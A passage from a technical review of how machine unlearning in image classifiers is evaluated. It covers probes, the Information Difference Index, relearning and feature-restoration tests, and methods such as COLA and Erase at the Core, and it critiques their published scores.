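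The combined score can be misleading, since random labelling beats the original model on it even though the random-label network gets five in six retained images wrong. The retrained model scores only 43.86 because the benchmark rewards knowledge deletion, which retraining does not achieve. When a request calls for retrain equivalence, the relevant comparison is the retrained model's forget accuracy of 71.20%.

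The supplement's face experiments show why the test images should be held out. On Lacuna-10, a set of photographs of ten celebrities, a new head on the retrained model's features recognised 81% of the forgotten photographs used to train the head, but only 64% of new ones.

Two of the supplement's retrained models look unreliable. Using their own heads, they correctly classify 38.60% of held-out forget-class images on Lacuna-100 (a larger face set) and 45.86% on the CUB bird photographs. A model trained from scratch without those labels should score zero. These models have probably learned from the forgotten labels somehow, so their probe results are poor targets. A quick check that a reference model has zero forget accuracy would catch this problem.

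### The Information Difference Index

A probe on the last layer's features gives little information about earlier layers. The Information Difference Index (IDI) of Jeon and colleagues covers several layers and tests whether an image belongs to the forget set, which is simpler than identifying its class.

Let $Y$ be 1 for a forget-set image and 0 for a retain-set image, and let $Z_\ell$ be the features at layer $\ell$. The mutual information $I(Z_\ell;Y)$ measures how much the features reduce uncertainty about $Y$. It is 0 if the features carry no information about $Y$, and it cannot exceed the entropy of $Y$, the total uncertainty in the label, which is about 0.47 bits if one image in ten belongs to the forget set.

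Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a large network, so Jeon and colleagues estimate it with a training objective called InfoNCE. They freeze the network up to layer $\ell$. The layers above it restart from random weights, gain a linear projection at the end, and together form a trainable function $f$. A second function $g$ consists of just two trainable vectors, $g(0)$ and $g(1)$. For a batch of $K$ images with features $z_k$ and labels $y_k$, training maximises

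$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{f(z_k)\cdot g(y_k)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(z_k)\cdot g(y_j)}} .$$

The value rises when an image's vector matches its own label better than the labels of the batch as a whole.

With only two labels, this amounts to training an ordinary classifier. Let $\pi_y$ be the share of the batch with label $y$, and define

$$q(y\mid z)=\frac{\pi_y\,e^{f(z)\cdot g(y)}}{\pi_0\,e^{f(z)\cdot g(0)}+\pi_1\,e^{f(z)\cdot g(1)}} .$$

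This is the probability that a two-way classifier gives to label $y$. The fraction inside the logarithm equals $q(y_k\mid z_k)/\pi_{y_k}$, so the expression is the uncertainty in the labels minus the classifier's average loss. IDI therefore depends on probes, one per layer, trained to separate forgotten images from retained ones. The probes are nonlinear except at the last layer, where only the projection remains. A badly trained probe has a higher loss, which makes the features seem to hold less information about the labels than they do.

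The last step compares three models. With superscripts $u$, $r$ and $o$ for the unlearned, retrained and original models,

$$\mathrm{IDI}=\frac{\sum_\ell\left[I(Z_\ell^{u};Y)-I(Z_\ell^{r};Y)\right]}{\sum_\ell\left[I(Z_\ell^{o};Y)-I(Z_\ell^{r};Y)\right]} .$$

The original model scores 1 and the retrained model scores 0. In practice, Jeon and colleagues sum over only the later blocks, because the original and retrained models hardly differ in the early ones. The calculation takes under five minutes for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

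Suppose the estimates at three layers are 0.44, 0.43 and 0.42 for the original model and 0.42, 0.39 and 0.36 for the retrained one. The total difference, 0.12, is the denominator of the IDI. An unlearned model with estimates of 0.43, 0.41 and 0.39 exceeds the retrained model by 0.06 in total, so its IDI is 0.5. A model with 0.44, 0.41 and 0.32 has an IDI of 0, because its deficit at the last layer cancels the excess at the other two. An auditor should therefore check each layer as well as the index.

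A negative IDI means the features carry less information about the forget set than the retrained model's features do. Jeon and colleagues call this over-unlearning. An untrained network with random weights scores −1.281 on CIFAR-10 and −2.955 on CIFAR-100, so a very low score can mean the features are useless.

Those two scores also measure how much information about the forgotten class a retrained model has. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model is 1.281 units above the random network, and the original is one unit above the retrained model. Training on the other nine classes alone therefore provides 1.281/2.281, or 56%, of the information about the forgotten class that full training adds to a random network. On CIFAR-100, the share is 75%.

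### How the index compares with the linear probe

The index and the linear probe largely agree on CIFAR-10. The last column puts Gao and colleagues' probe results on the index's scale, where the retrained model is 0 and the original is 1.

| Method | IDI, ImageNet-1K, five classes | IDI, CIFAR-10, one class | Rescaled probe, CIFAR-10, one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head distillation | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |
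| SalUn | 0.343 | 0.936 | 0.91 |
| Random labels | 1.002 | 0.830 | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.102 | 0.671 | 0.74 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.328 | 0.334 | – |
| COLA | 0.040 | 0.010 | – |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | −0.056 | −0.15 |

Two research groups trained these CIFAR-10 networks separately and tested them in different ways, so the agreement is good evidence that both tests detect the same thing.

Head distillation, which edits only the head, scores exactly 1 because its features are the original model's. It still passes the output tests at the larger scale of ImageNet-1K, where it brought forget accuracy to zero in under five minutes and had a test accuracy of 75.60%, against 75.88% for the retrained model.

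A method's score on one task does not carry over to another. SCRUB scores close to a retrained model on CIFAR-10 but keeps about half of the excess information on ImageNet-1K, while SalUn goes from 0.936 on CIFAR-10 to a better score of 0.343 on ImageNet-1K. Scores also depend on the kind of request. When Jeon and colleagues removed 500 random images from every CIFAR-10 class, random labelling scored 0.084, compared with 0.830 for class removal, and gradient ascent scored 0.924, compared with 0.334.

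They also tried membership inference on the internal activations. On CIFAR-100, the attack identified forget-set images with 53.13% success in the original model, 52.87% in the retrained one and 53.20% in a network with random weights, so it could not distinguish the three networks.

IDI needs a retrained model as its zero point. Jeon and colleagues suggest that a model owner who doesn't have one could use another unlearned model instead. A score of 0 would then mean only that the two unlearned models contain the same amount of information.

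### COLA and the size of the forget set

The same paper proposes COLA (collapse and align), an unlearning method with two phases. In the collapse phase, a contrastive loss pulls together the features of retain-set images that share a class and pushes different classes apart. COLA does not train on the forget set, and relies on the forgotten images' features falling into the retained groups as those groups tighten. The align phase then trains the whole network on the retain set as usual, so that the head fits the new features.

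This nearly matches retraining by the paper's own measurements, with an IDI of 0.010 on CIFAR-10 and 0.040 on ImageNet-1K. The ImageNet-1K run took just under three hours, compared with 44 hours for retraining, and test accuracy was slightly higher than the retrained model's.

COLA's score of 0.040 on ImageNet-1K comes from forgetting only five classes, whose images can join the groups formed by the 995 retained classes. If 100 classes were forgotten, more of them would probably have their closest neighbours in the forget set too, and COLA's loss does not directly break up a group of forgotten images. The score is therefore evidence only about small forget sets. Running COLA on five and on 100 classes, and scoring both with the same estimator, would show whether the number of forgotten classes matters.

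### A head trained only on the retain set

A probe trained without the forget set cannot measure forgetting. In a CIFAR-100 experiment with 20 forgotten classes, Dolgova and colleagues replaced each model's head with a new one trained only on the retain set. Forget accuracy was 0.0% for all eight unlearning methods, including influence unlearning, whose own head still classified 100% of the forget set correctly.

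This result occurs because a forgotten class is never the right answer in the new head's training data, so training lowers that class's score on every image, whatever the features contain. The head can still reveal damage to the retained classes. Its test accuracy was 66.6% with the features left by random labelling, compared with 70.8% with the retrained model's features. Testing what the features contain about the forgotten classes requires training the head on at least some labelled examples of them.

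### What a linear probe misses

A linear probe can also fail where a more flexible classifier succeeds. Suppose a retained class has features at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and a forgotten class has features at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both classes have their mean at the origin, and no straight line separates them, but a classifier that multiplies the two coordinates tells them apart every time.

Cai and colleagues found the same effect in real features when they compared a linear probe with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small nonlinear network. LEACE edits features so that all classes have the same mean. QLEACE also equalises their covariances, which describe how each class spreads around its mean. The figures are percentage accuracies on the forgotten classes, averaged over 21 combinations of dataset, network and forget-set size.

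| Features | Linear probe | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.11 | 82.65 |
| Retrained | 78.44 | 80.94 |
| LEACE | 22.83 | 71.01 |
| QLEACE | 0.11 | 9.27 |

On the original and retrained models, the MLP scores only about 2.5 points higher than a linear probe, so a linear probe is usually enough for unedited features. After LEACE, the MLP scores 48 points higher, so a nonlinear probe is essential when an unlearning method works by removing what a linear classifier would use.

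Even when no probe can identify an image's class, a detector may still be able to tell that the class was forgotten. After Cai and colleagues applied their ERASE method to 20 CIFAR-100 classes, a linear probe recognised only 0.06% of the forgotten images. They then trained a detector to distinguish forgotten images from retained ones, without identifying the class. It ranked a random forgotten image above a random retained one 90.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. If the request also requires that the forgotten classes be undetectable, the auditor needs to run this two-way test as well.

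### Noise when few classes are forgotten

The number of test images limits how small a difference a probe can detect. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, CIFAR-100 has 100 and Tiny-ImageNet has 50. If the true accuracy is 75%, the standard error for one class is about 1.4, 4.3 and 6.1 percentage points respectively. The 15-point excess after random labelling on CIFAR-10 is therefore far too large to be sampling noise, but the same excess on a single Tiny-ImageNet class would be much less certain.

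The probe's accuracy also varies with which classes are forgotten. Cai and colleagues tested LOFT, a method that projects features to remove the forgotten classes, on three choices of CIFAR-100 classes. With one class forgotten, the probe's accuracy averaged 67.33% with a standard deviation of 23.01 points. With 20 classes forgotten, it averaged 56.32% with a standard deviation of 0.67 points.

When a request is to remove one particular class, the auditor cannot reduce noise by averaging results over several classes. The auditor can still reduce it by collecting more test images of that class, training several probes and several retrained models, and comparing the models image by image on the same test set.

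## Testing whether forgotten behaviour returns after an intervention or further training

A linear probe shows what a new classifier can learn from labelled images of every class. Researchers have also trained unlearned models on only some of the forgotten images, adapted them to new tasks, and edited their activations.

### One training step on the head

The formula for agreement under later training gave the gap that opens on one image after a training step on another. Proposition 3.1 of Dolgova and colleagues adds up these gaps over every choice of training image. Take $n$ images on which the retrained and unlearned models have identical outputs. For each image $x_i$, start again from the same two models, take one gradient step on the head alone, and let $F_{r,i}$ and $F_{u,i}$ be their outputs on all $n$ images afterwards. As before, $\eta$ is the step size and $g_i$ the derivative of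 the loss with respect to the logits, which must not be zero. If the rows of $H_r$ and $H_u$ are the two models' features for the $n$ images, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lVert F_{r,i}-F_{u,i}\rVert_F^2}{\eta^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2}=\lVert H_rH_r^\top-H_uH_u^\top\rVert_F^2\;\ge\;\lVert \tilde H_r\tilde H_r^\top-\tilde H_u\tilde H_u^\top\rVert_F^2 .$$

A tilde marks features after subtracting each column's average, as in CKA. The left side is the total disagreement after training, adjusted for step size, and equals the squared difference between the two models' tables of inner products.

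The smallest case has one image and one feature. Again let the retrained model's feature be 1 and the unlearned model's 2, now with head weights of 1 and 0.5, so both output 1. A step on the head subtracts $\eta g$ times the feature from the weight. The new outputs are

$$(1-\eta g)\times 1 = 1-\eta g,\qquad (0.5-2\eta g)\times 2 = 1-4\eta g .$$

The predictions have moved by amounts in the ratio 1 to 4, as before. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $g = 1$, they are now 0.9 and 0.6. The gap between them is $3\eta g$, and its square divided by $\eta^2g^2$ is 9, which matches the right side of the equation, $(1-4)^2$.

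The lower bound in the proposition is zero here because the features of a single image equal their own average, so centring them gives zero. A small difference between centred features therefore does not guarantee that two models will remain similar.

This gap is only a difference in speed, since the two models would agree after every step if the unlearned model's step size were a quarter as large. A missing feature is more serious. In the four-image example used for CKA, suppose the retrained model has both columns $a$ and $b$, the unlearned model has only $a$, and both currently output $a$. The sum in the proposition is then $(b\cdot b)^2=16$, and no choice of step size removes it. If the next task depends on $b$, only the retrained model's head can learn that task.

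*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a score based on how quickly a model relearns the forgotten data. Speed alone can mislead about what a model's features contain, since the unlearned model above moves four times as fast as the retrained one even though its feature is no more informative. Testers who time relearning should at least report the size of the features and run the same test on a retrained model.

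### Relearning from half of the forget set

Dolgova and colleagues tested whether further training restores forgotten classes in a CIFAR-100 experiment, where ViT-Tiny had to forget one class from each of the 20 groups. They used 20 random seeds for the original model, the retrained model and each of eight unlearning methods. For every model, they froze the features and replaced the head with a new one trained on the retain set plus half of the forget-set images. They measured accuracy on the whole forget set and compared it with the retrained model's accuracy after the same treatment.

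After partial relearning, models whose features differed more from the retrained model's, as measured by a two-way score for missing and surplus features, generally had accuracies further from the retrained model's. Representation Unlearning was the closest to retraining on the usual accuracy measures but had one of the largest gaps after partial relearning. The original model and the model produced by influence unlearning formed a separate cluster, as expected from their similar features.

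Some models recovered the forgotten classes more fully than the retrained model did, and others less fully. An auditor who looks only for unusually good recovery would miss the second group, whose features no longer support distinctions that the retrained model's features still do.

The retrained ViT-Tiny is an imperfect reference because, like the original, it started from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of images in about 21,000 categories, before it learned from the retain set. Some of what it can relearn may come from that earlier training. The pattern also appeared in a ResNet-56, including when the forget set was only 4.64% of the training images and consisted of marine animals on blue backgrounds and plants on green ones. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the unlearned models were too similar to one another to rank.

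### Transfer to new tasks

The same frozen features were also tested on new tasks. The table shows the accuracy of new heads trained on the Flowers-102 photographs, beside the score for features that the retrained model has and the other model lacks. LTD and AMUN are other unlearning methods.

| Model | Missing features | Accuracy on flowers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.29 |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.71 |
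| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.69 |
| Representation Unlearning | 0.079 | 85.61 |
| LTD | 0.099 | 85.49 |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.40 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.139 | 79.62 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.44 |
| AMUN | 0.151 | 78.00 |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.46 |

Only NegGrad+ is out of order, with better accuracy than expected from its score. Dolgova and colleagues found a similar relationship on Oxford-IIIT Pets, a set of cat and dog photographs.

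The damage may come mainly from large updates that overwrote useful features from the ImageNet-21K weights, rather than from forgetting. Fine-tuning lowered the score on the flowers by ten points, even though it has no step aimed at the forget set and uses the same images as retraining. The learning rates tried for most of the unlearning methods ranged from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-1}$, while the original training used $5\times10^{-5}$. Fine-tuning the original model on all of its data with the same fine-tuning settings would distinguish between the two explanations.

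A good transfer result isn't evidence of forgetting either. Influence unlearning almost matched the retrained model on flowers, but its accuracy on the forget set was still 100%.

### Adding and removing the mismatched features

To find out whether the mismatched features cause these gaps, Dolgova and colleagues changed them directly. They paired each unlearned model with the retrained model of the same random seed and split each model's features into their main directions of variation. They then made two kinds of change:

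- Injection adds the retrained model's response along a missing direction to the unlearned model's features, as a new column.
- Ablation removes the unlearned model's response along a direction that the retrained model lacks.

They applied these changes at four levels, correcting at least a quarter, a half, three-quarters and all of the measured mismatch. At each level they trained a new head on the modified features.

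For SalUn, injecting the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and pets. Combining injection with ablation also brought its partial relearning results much closer to those of the retrained model. Results for LTD, AMUN and NegGrad+ shifted in the same direction, and the relearning results held on forget-set images that were not used to choose the changes.

As a control, the researchers injected the same number of random features. These did not produce the same improvement on flowers or pets, and could hardly have done so, because each was a projection of the unlearned model's own activations. Such a projection is a weighted sum of columns the linear head already had, so adding it gives the head no new information. A stricter control would inject features from the original model, which transfers almost as well as the retrained one. If those helped just as much, the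 experiment would show that unlearning had lost useful features, but not that the features had to come from retraining.

The controls for partial relearning are more informative. With SalUn, ablating features and injecting random ones also reduced the gap, though by less, so removing surplus features explains part of the reduction. With AMUN, whose gap had the opposite sign, the same control widened the gap, while using the retrained model's features narrowed it, so AMUN's main problem seems to be the features it lost. None of this offers a practical way to repair a model, because the retrained model's features are only available to an owner who already has that model.

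### Putting the original model's features back

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an intervention that needs no further training of the classifier. They restored parts of the original model's activations inside the unlearned model while it processed an image. If the model then predicted the forgotten class again, they concluded that unlearning had only suppressed the class.

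Their tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. The test has four steps:

1. Find the autoencoder features that best pick out the forgotten class, meaning that they are active on most of its images and on few others. The researchers kept 20 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.
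2. Pass an image of the forgotten class through both models up to a chosen layer, and encode both sets of activations.
3. Move the unlearned model's values for the selected features towards the original model's.
4. Rebuild the activations and pass them through the remaining layers of the unlearned model.

The original model's accuracy depends on the selected features. Removing the 20 CIFAR-10 features for "bird" lowered accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 points, depending on the layer, and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than a quarter of a point.

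Jang and colleagues tested 12 methods, including retraining, on ViT-B/16, an image transformer with 12 layers. The forgotten class was "bird" in CIFAR-10 and "gas pump" in ImageNette. The table gives forget accuracy in percent before the intervention and its range after the intervention across layers 8, 9 and 10. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an incompetent teacher on the forget set. EU-K retrains only the last layers from scratch.

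| Method | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | ImageNette, before | ImageNette, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from a checkpoint | 0.0 | 95.7–99.6 | 0.0 | 43.4–99.0 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 4.3–99.8 |
| SCRUB | 6.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.3–95.9 |
| SSD | 1.3 | 2.2–48.3 | 0.0 | 13.6–38.6 |
| Bad Teacher | 9.5 | 0.0–0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2–7.4 |
| EU-K | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Eight of the 12 methods returned to more than 80% on both datasets at one or more layers. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress a class, but that EU-K deletes it.

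### What the restored accuracy measures

That conclusion depends on the rule for changing a feature. If $z^{o}_j$ and $z^{u}_j$ are the original and unlearned models' values for feature $j$, the new value is

$$\hat z_j = z^{u}_j+\alpha\,(z^{o}_j-z^{u}_j),\qquad \alpha=10 .$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ would restore the original value. Setting it to 10 multiplies the difference between the original and unlearned values by ten, which overshoots the original. For a feature whose value was 1 in the original model, the rule gives 1.9 if unlearning reduced it to 0.9, and 10 if unlearning removed it completely. If unlearning left the feature alone, the rule changes nothing.

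If unlearning edits only the head, the model keeps the original's features, so $z^{u}_j=z^{o}_j$ at every layer. The intervention then does nothing and forget accuracy stays at zero, so the test would wrongly count the plainest case of superficial forgetting as deletion.

| Layers up to the intervention | Layers after it | Expected forget accuracy after restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Still compute the class features | No longer respond to them | Near zero |
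| No longer compute them | Still respond to them | High |
| No longer compute them | No longer respond to them | Near zero |

A high score is therefore evidence that the later layers still respond to the class features. It does not show that the earlier layers still compute those features, because the original model supplied their values. A linear probe on the unlearned model's own activations at the same layer would test the earlier layers directly.

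SCRUB's results on ImageNette fit this reading. Restoring the features at layers 8 and 9 raised forget accuracy to only 0.26% and 0.52%, but restoring them at layer 10 raised it to 95.87%. Unlearning seems to have changed how layer 10 processes its input, while the later layers can still use the restored features.

EU-K's zero is weak evidence of deletion for the same reason. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) introduced the method as EU-k, where $k$ is the number of final layers to retrain. The earlier layers stay as they were in the original model. If the reset covered only layers above the tenth, the activations at all three tested layers would be identical to the original's, and the intervention would have no effect. In the 2022 paper's class-removal tests, retraining the last layer alone was enough to match full retraining.

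The retrained model started from an ImageNet-21K checkpoint and then trained on the retain set, yet the intervention still brought its accuracy on CIFAR-10 birds above 95% at every layer. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features that survive from pretraining, which is plausible because ImageNet-21K includes many kinds of bird. A model owner who must remove all knowledge of a class therefore has to consider the checkpoint's training data too.

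But pretraining does not explain why the head predicted "bird". The head was retrained without bird images, so it could learn only to keep the bird score low on the other nine classes. An amplified activation unlike any of those nine might give "bird" the highest score simply because no other class matches. The project's published code, Yurim990507's *Suppression or Deletion*, applies the intervention only to images of the forgotten class, so the accuracies cannot rule this out. It would help to report results at $\alpha=1$, which the code can already produce, and to inject equally large changes along unrelated features to see whether the model still predicts "bird".

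### Relearning without real images

Someone who receives only the unlearned model may have neither the original model nor any of its training images. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, September 2026) audits ten unlearning methods under this restriction. Its procedure freezes the feature extractor and updates the head using synthetic feature vectors. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks that had each forgotten one class, measured on real test images of that class after the update. The accuracies are averaged over ten choices of class per dataset.

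| Model | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 32.7 | 46.7 | 39.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 23.1 | 69.3 | 30.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 32.0 | 33.5 | 37.8 |
| SCRUB | 33.2 | 75.0 | 35.8 |
| Random labels | 71.6 | 81.9 | 49.6 |
| SalUn | 80.9 | 35.7 | 22.8 |
| DELETE | 95.2 | 61.4 | 33.8 |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2 | 97.1 | 44.2 |

Before the update, forget accuracy averaged under 4% for these models, apart from 12.8% for random labels and 8.4% for SalUn on CIFAR-10. The update lowered accuracy on the retained classes by a few points, for instance from 94.97% to 90.82% for the DELETE model on CIFAR-10.

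The CIFAR-10 results, taken relative to the retrained model, agree well with the linear probe results of Gao and colleagues. Random labelling and SalUn are far above the retrained model, SCRUB is close to it, and NegGrad+ is below it.

Unlearned models exceed the retrained model much less often than Dehghani and colleagues' headline scores suggest. They combine recovery of the forgotten class and preservation of the others into a score from 0 to 1, and report each method's largest excess over the retrained model across the ten classes. The largest of ten noisy differences tends to be positive even when the average difference is zero. For SCRUB on CIFAR-10, the largest excess is 0.12, but the average is about 0.01. On Tiny-ImageNet, every method has a positive maximum, but only random labelling and Bad Teacher have a higher average forget accuracy than the retrained model.

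The audit's results also differ sharply from those of the autoencoder test. On ViT-B/16 and CIFAR-10, restoring the original model's features left the Bad Teacher model with less than 1% accuracy on birds. After the source-free update, Bad Teacher models recognised at least 95.5% of the images in every forgotten class, compared with an average of 12.4% for retrained models. SCRUB's accuracy was 100% after restoration but averaged 7.1% after the source-free update. The two groups trained their networks separately, so some of the difference may come from their settings. But the results would also fit if Bad Teacher leaves the class features largely intact, so restoring them changes little, while SCRUB changes the features but leaves the later layers responsive to the original ones.

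Dehghani and colleagues used a held-out validation set to choose when to stop the update. If that set contained real images, the results may overstate what an outsider with no data could achieve.

A failure to recover the class is weaker evidence than a success. When DELETE was used to remove five CIFAR-100 classes at once, the source-free update recovered none of them (0.0% forget accuracy). A comparison method given five real images of each class reached 39.0% on the same model, against 8.2% on the retrained one. An auditor who recovers nothing without real images should therefore repeat the test with a few labelled ones.

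## Training the whole network to forget

If an unlearning method's loss depends only on outputs, training can lower that loss while leaving the internal features almost unchanged. DUCK and contrastive unlearning apply a loss to the features, but only at one layer.

DUCK moves forget-set features towards the nearest wrong class centre and retain-set features towards their own class centres. In a network close to neural collapse, the features of most images in a forgotten class would move towards the same wrong centre, so they would stay grouped together. A new classifier could still recognise the class until it merged with the other class.

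Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Unlearning* that methods based on inputs, outputs and the classification loss can forget poorly or harm the model. Their method compares each forget-set image with a sample of retain-set images and protects the retained classes with ordinary classification training.

Erase at the Core, from the paper by Lee and colleagues that defined superficial forgetting, extends contrastive unlearning to several depths of the network. It is the most direct attempt so far to make a whole image classifier forget.

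### How Erase at the Core works

A ResNet-50 has four stages, and Erase at the Core applies its losses after each one. The first three stages each get an auxiliary module, a stack of convolutional blocks followed by a linear classifier. The module after stage 1 has three blocks, the next has two and the last has one. Stage 4 needs no module because the model's own head follows it.

Before unlearning starts, the modules' blocks are trained for 80 passes through all the training data, including the forget set, while the original network stays frozen. This training uses supervised contrastive learning, which groups images by class, as in COLA's collapse phase. The modules therefore begin unlearning with embeddings that already separate the classes to be forgotten. Their classifiers start from random weights and are trained only during unlearning.

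Each unlearning step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of forget-set images and a batch of retain-set images.
2. At each of the four points, compute an embedding of every image and scale it to length 1.
3. Compute a contrastive loss that falls as the forget-set embeddings become more similar to the retain-set ones.
4. Compute the usual classification loss (cross-entropy) of that point's classifier on the retain-set images.
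5. Add up the losses and update the feature extractor, the head and the modules together.

The total loss is

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{l=1}^{4} w_l\left(1.5\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CU}}^{l}+1.5\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}^{l}\right),\qquad w=(0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.8,\ 1.0),$$

where CU stands for contrastive unlearning and CE for cross-entropy. The weights rise with depth because later layers hold more of the information that separates classes.

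Lee and colleagues ran this for 20 epochs, compared with 182 for the original training. They acknowledge that the extra losses add computation but give no running times. Training the modules takes another 80 passes, though an owner could do this before any unlearning request arrives. The modules have learned from the forget set, so the owner should delete all copies once unlearning is finished.

### What the contrastive loss does to the forgotten features

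A contrastive loss usually has a denominator. It divides an image's similarity to the images it should resemble by its similarity to a larger set, so it cannot fall merely because everything has become more alike. The loss in *Erase at the Core* has no denominator, either in the equation or in the pseudocode. For forget-set embeddings $z_i$, retain-set embeddings $z_j$ and temperature $\tau$, it is

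$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CU}}=-\frac{1}{|B_f||B_r|}\sum_{i,j}\log e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}=-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\bar z_f\cdot\bar z_r .$$

The logarithm cancels the exponential, which leaves only the inner product of the mean forget-set embedding $\bar z_f$ and the mean retain-set embedding $\bar z_r$.

The loss therefore pulls every forget-set image's embedding towards the same target, $\bar z_r$, whatever the image's class and whichever retained images it already resembles. If the retain-set embeddings stay fixed, the loss is lowest when all the forget-set embeddings point in the same direction as $\bar z_r$. Lee and colleagues describe the aim as diffusing forgotten images among the retained ones, but this formula doesn't spread them out. Any spreading would have to come from the rest of training, or from details of the code that the paper leaves out.

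The loss can also fall without any forgetting. For example, if a forgotten class has the single feature 1 and a retained class has −1, their cosine is −1, and the loss is 14.3 at the paper's temperature of 0.07. If every image then gains a second feature equal to 10, the classes become (1, 10) and (−1, 10). The cosine rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to −14.0, but a linear probe can separate the classes as easily as before. CKA with the original features would still be 1, since adding the same value to every image does not affect it.

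In practice, training did more than add a shared vector, since CKA with the original fell a long way.

### Results on ImageNet-1K

Lee and colleagues tested ten methods on a ResNet-50 that had to forget 100 random ImageNet-1K classes. They computed CKA between each model and the original on test images from the forgotten classes. They also computed IDI over the network's last three blocks but reported only its absolute value, so the results don't show whether a model holds more forget-label information than the retrained model or less.

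| Model | Test forget accuracy (%) | Test retain accuracy (%) | CKA with original | Absolute IDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.10 | 76.47 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 77.62 | 0.862 | 0.000 |
| Pseudo-labels | 0.42 | 75.59 | 0.960 | 0.778 |
| DELETE | 1.22 | 77.24 | 0.972 | 0.726 |
| DUCK | 0.02 | 72.34 | 0.902 | 0.538 |
| COLA | 0.00 | 73.77 | 0.893 | 0.867 |
| SCRUB | 1.10 | 65.68 | 0.526 | 0.702 |
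| SalUn | 21.26 | 35.89 | 0.091 | 0.421 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 0.00 | 75.49 | 0.695 | 0.403 |
| Erase at the Core | 0.00 | 73.84 | 0.387 | 0.051 |

Erase at the Core forgets completely at the output, and its IDI is by far the closest to the retrained model's, but it loses 2.6 points of test accuracy on the retained classes. Single-layer contrastive unlearning loses only one point, but it leaves about 40% of the difference in information between the original and retrained models.

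COLA scores 0.867 here, much worse than the 0.040 that Jeon and colleagues measured with only five forgotten classes. The two groups trained their networks separately, so different settings may explain part of the gap, but the result fits the suspicion that COLA works only for small forget sets.

### Far from the original, but in which direction?

The retrained model, which never saw the forgotten classes, has a CKA of 0.862 with the original model. Erase at the Core scores 0.387, so it is much farther from the original than the retrained model is. The CKA column therefore needs a different reading from that of Lee and colleagues, who treat a lower score as better.

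Erase at the Core does not report how similar its unlearned model is to the retrained model, but the published scores set an upper limit. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and the angles between three models obey the triangle inequality. The original model is about 30.5 degrees from the retrained model and about 67.2 degrees from the unlearned one. The retrained and unlearned models must then be at least 36.8 degrees apart, so their CKA is at most 0.80.

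Before unlearning, the original model has a CKA of 0.86 with the retrained model. If each published score was computed on the full set of test images at once, Erase at the Core made the features for the forgotten classes less like the retrained model's than they were before.

The good IDI is compatible with this because IDI depends on whether a classifier can tell forgotten images from retained ones, while CKA on the forgotten images alone depends on how those images are arranged among themselves. A loss that pulls all 100 classes towards one direction would disrupt that arrangement. But it cannot have pulled the forgotten images into a separate, compact group, because they would then be easy to detect and the IDI would be high.

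The search for images similar to a Rottweiler also suggests that some class structure survived. The closest match after Erase at the Core was still another Rottweiler, the same image that the retrained model returned. The second match was a Labrador retriever for both of these models and a coonhound for the original. This is a single query, so it is weak evidence about the other 99 classes.

Dolgova and colleagues warn against treating movement away from the original model as success, because some methods in their experiments moved far from it without approaching the retrained model. Those methods fail a request that requires equivalence to a retrained model. It is unknown whether Erase at the Core comes closer to knowledge deletion, because Lee and colleagues did not train a linear probe to recognise the forgotten classes.

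### A score that ranks retraining below SalUn

Lee and colleagues combine their measurements by taking the harmonic mean of nine scores, each out of 100. Four are based on accuracy on the forget and retain sets, for both training and test images. Three measure how close nearest-neighbour accuracy on other datasets is to the retrained model's. One uses IDI, and the last is 100 minus the CKA with the original model, expressed as a percentage.

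They do not give the retrained model a combined score. It can be calculated from their table: six of its nine scores are 100, and the others are 84.47 and 77.62 for retain accuracy and $100-86.19=13.81$ for CKA. The result is

$$\frac{9}{\frac{6}{100}+\frac{1}{84.47}+\frac{1}{77.62}+\frac{1}{13.81}}=57.3 .$$

SalUn's published score of 59.63 puts it above retraining, even though the model classifies barely a third of the retained test images correctly. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well a model imitates retraining.

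The next table shows how the scores change if the CKA part instead measures closeness to the retrained model's value, as $100-|\mathrm{CKA}-86.19|$. The retrained model's first score and the whole last column were calculated separately, using the published measurements.

| Model | Combined score as defined in the paper | Score with CKA judged against retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 57.3 | 95.0 |
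| Contrastive unlearning | 70.7 | 84.5 |
| Erase at the Core | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| DUCK | 44.7 | 81.5 |
| DELETE | 19.2 | 72.6 |
| SCRUB | 66.3 | 69.4 |
| Pseudo-labels | 24.2 | 67.9 |
| COLA | 36.5 | 55.1 |
| SalUn | 59.6 | 49.0 |

Under the revised score, Erase at the Core drops from a 15-point lead to just behind contrastive unlearning. The revised score is still crude, because two models can be equally far from the original model in different directions. But the drop shows that the large lead depends on treating more distance from the original as always better.

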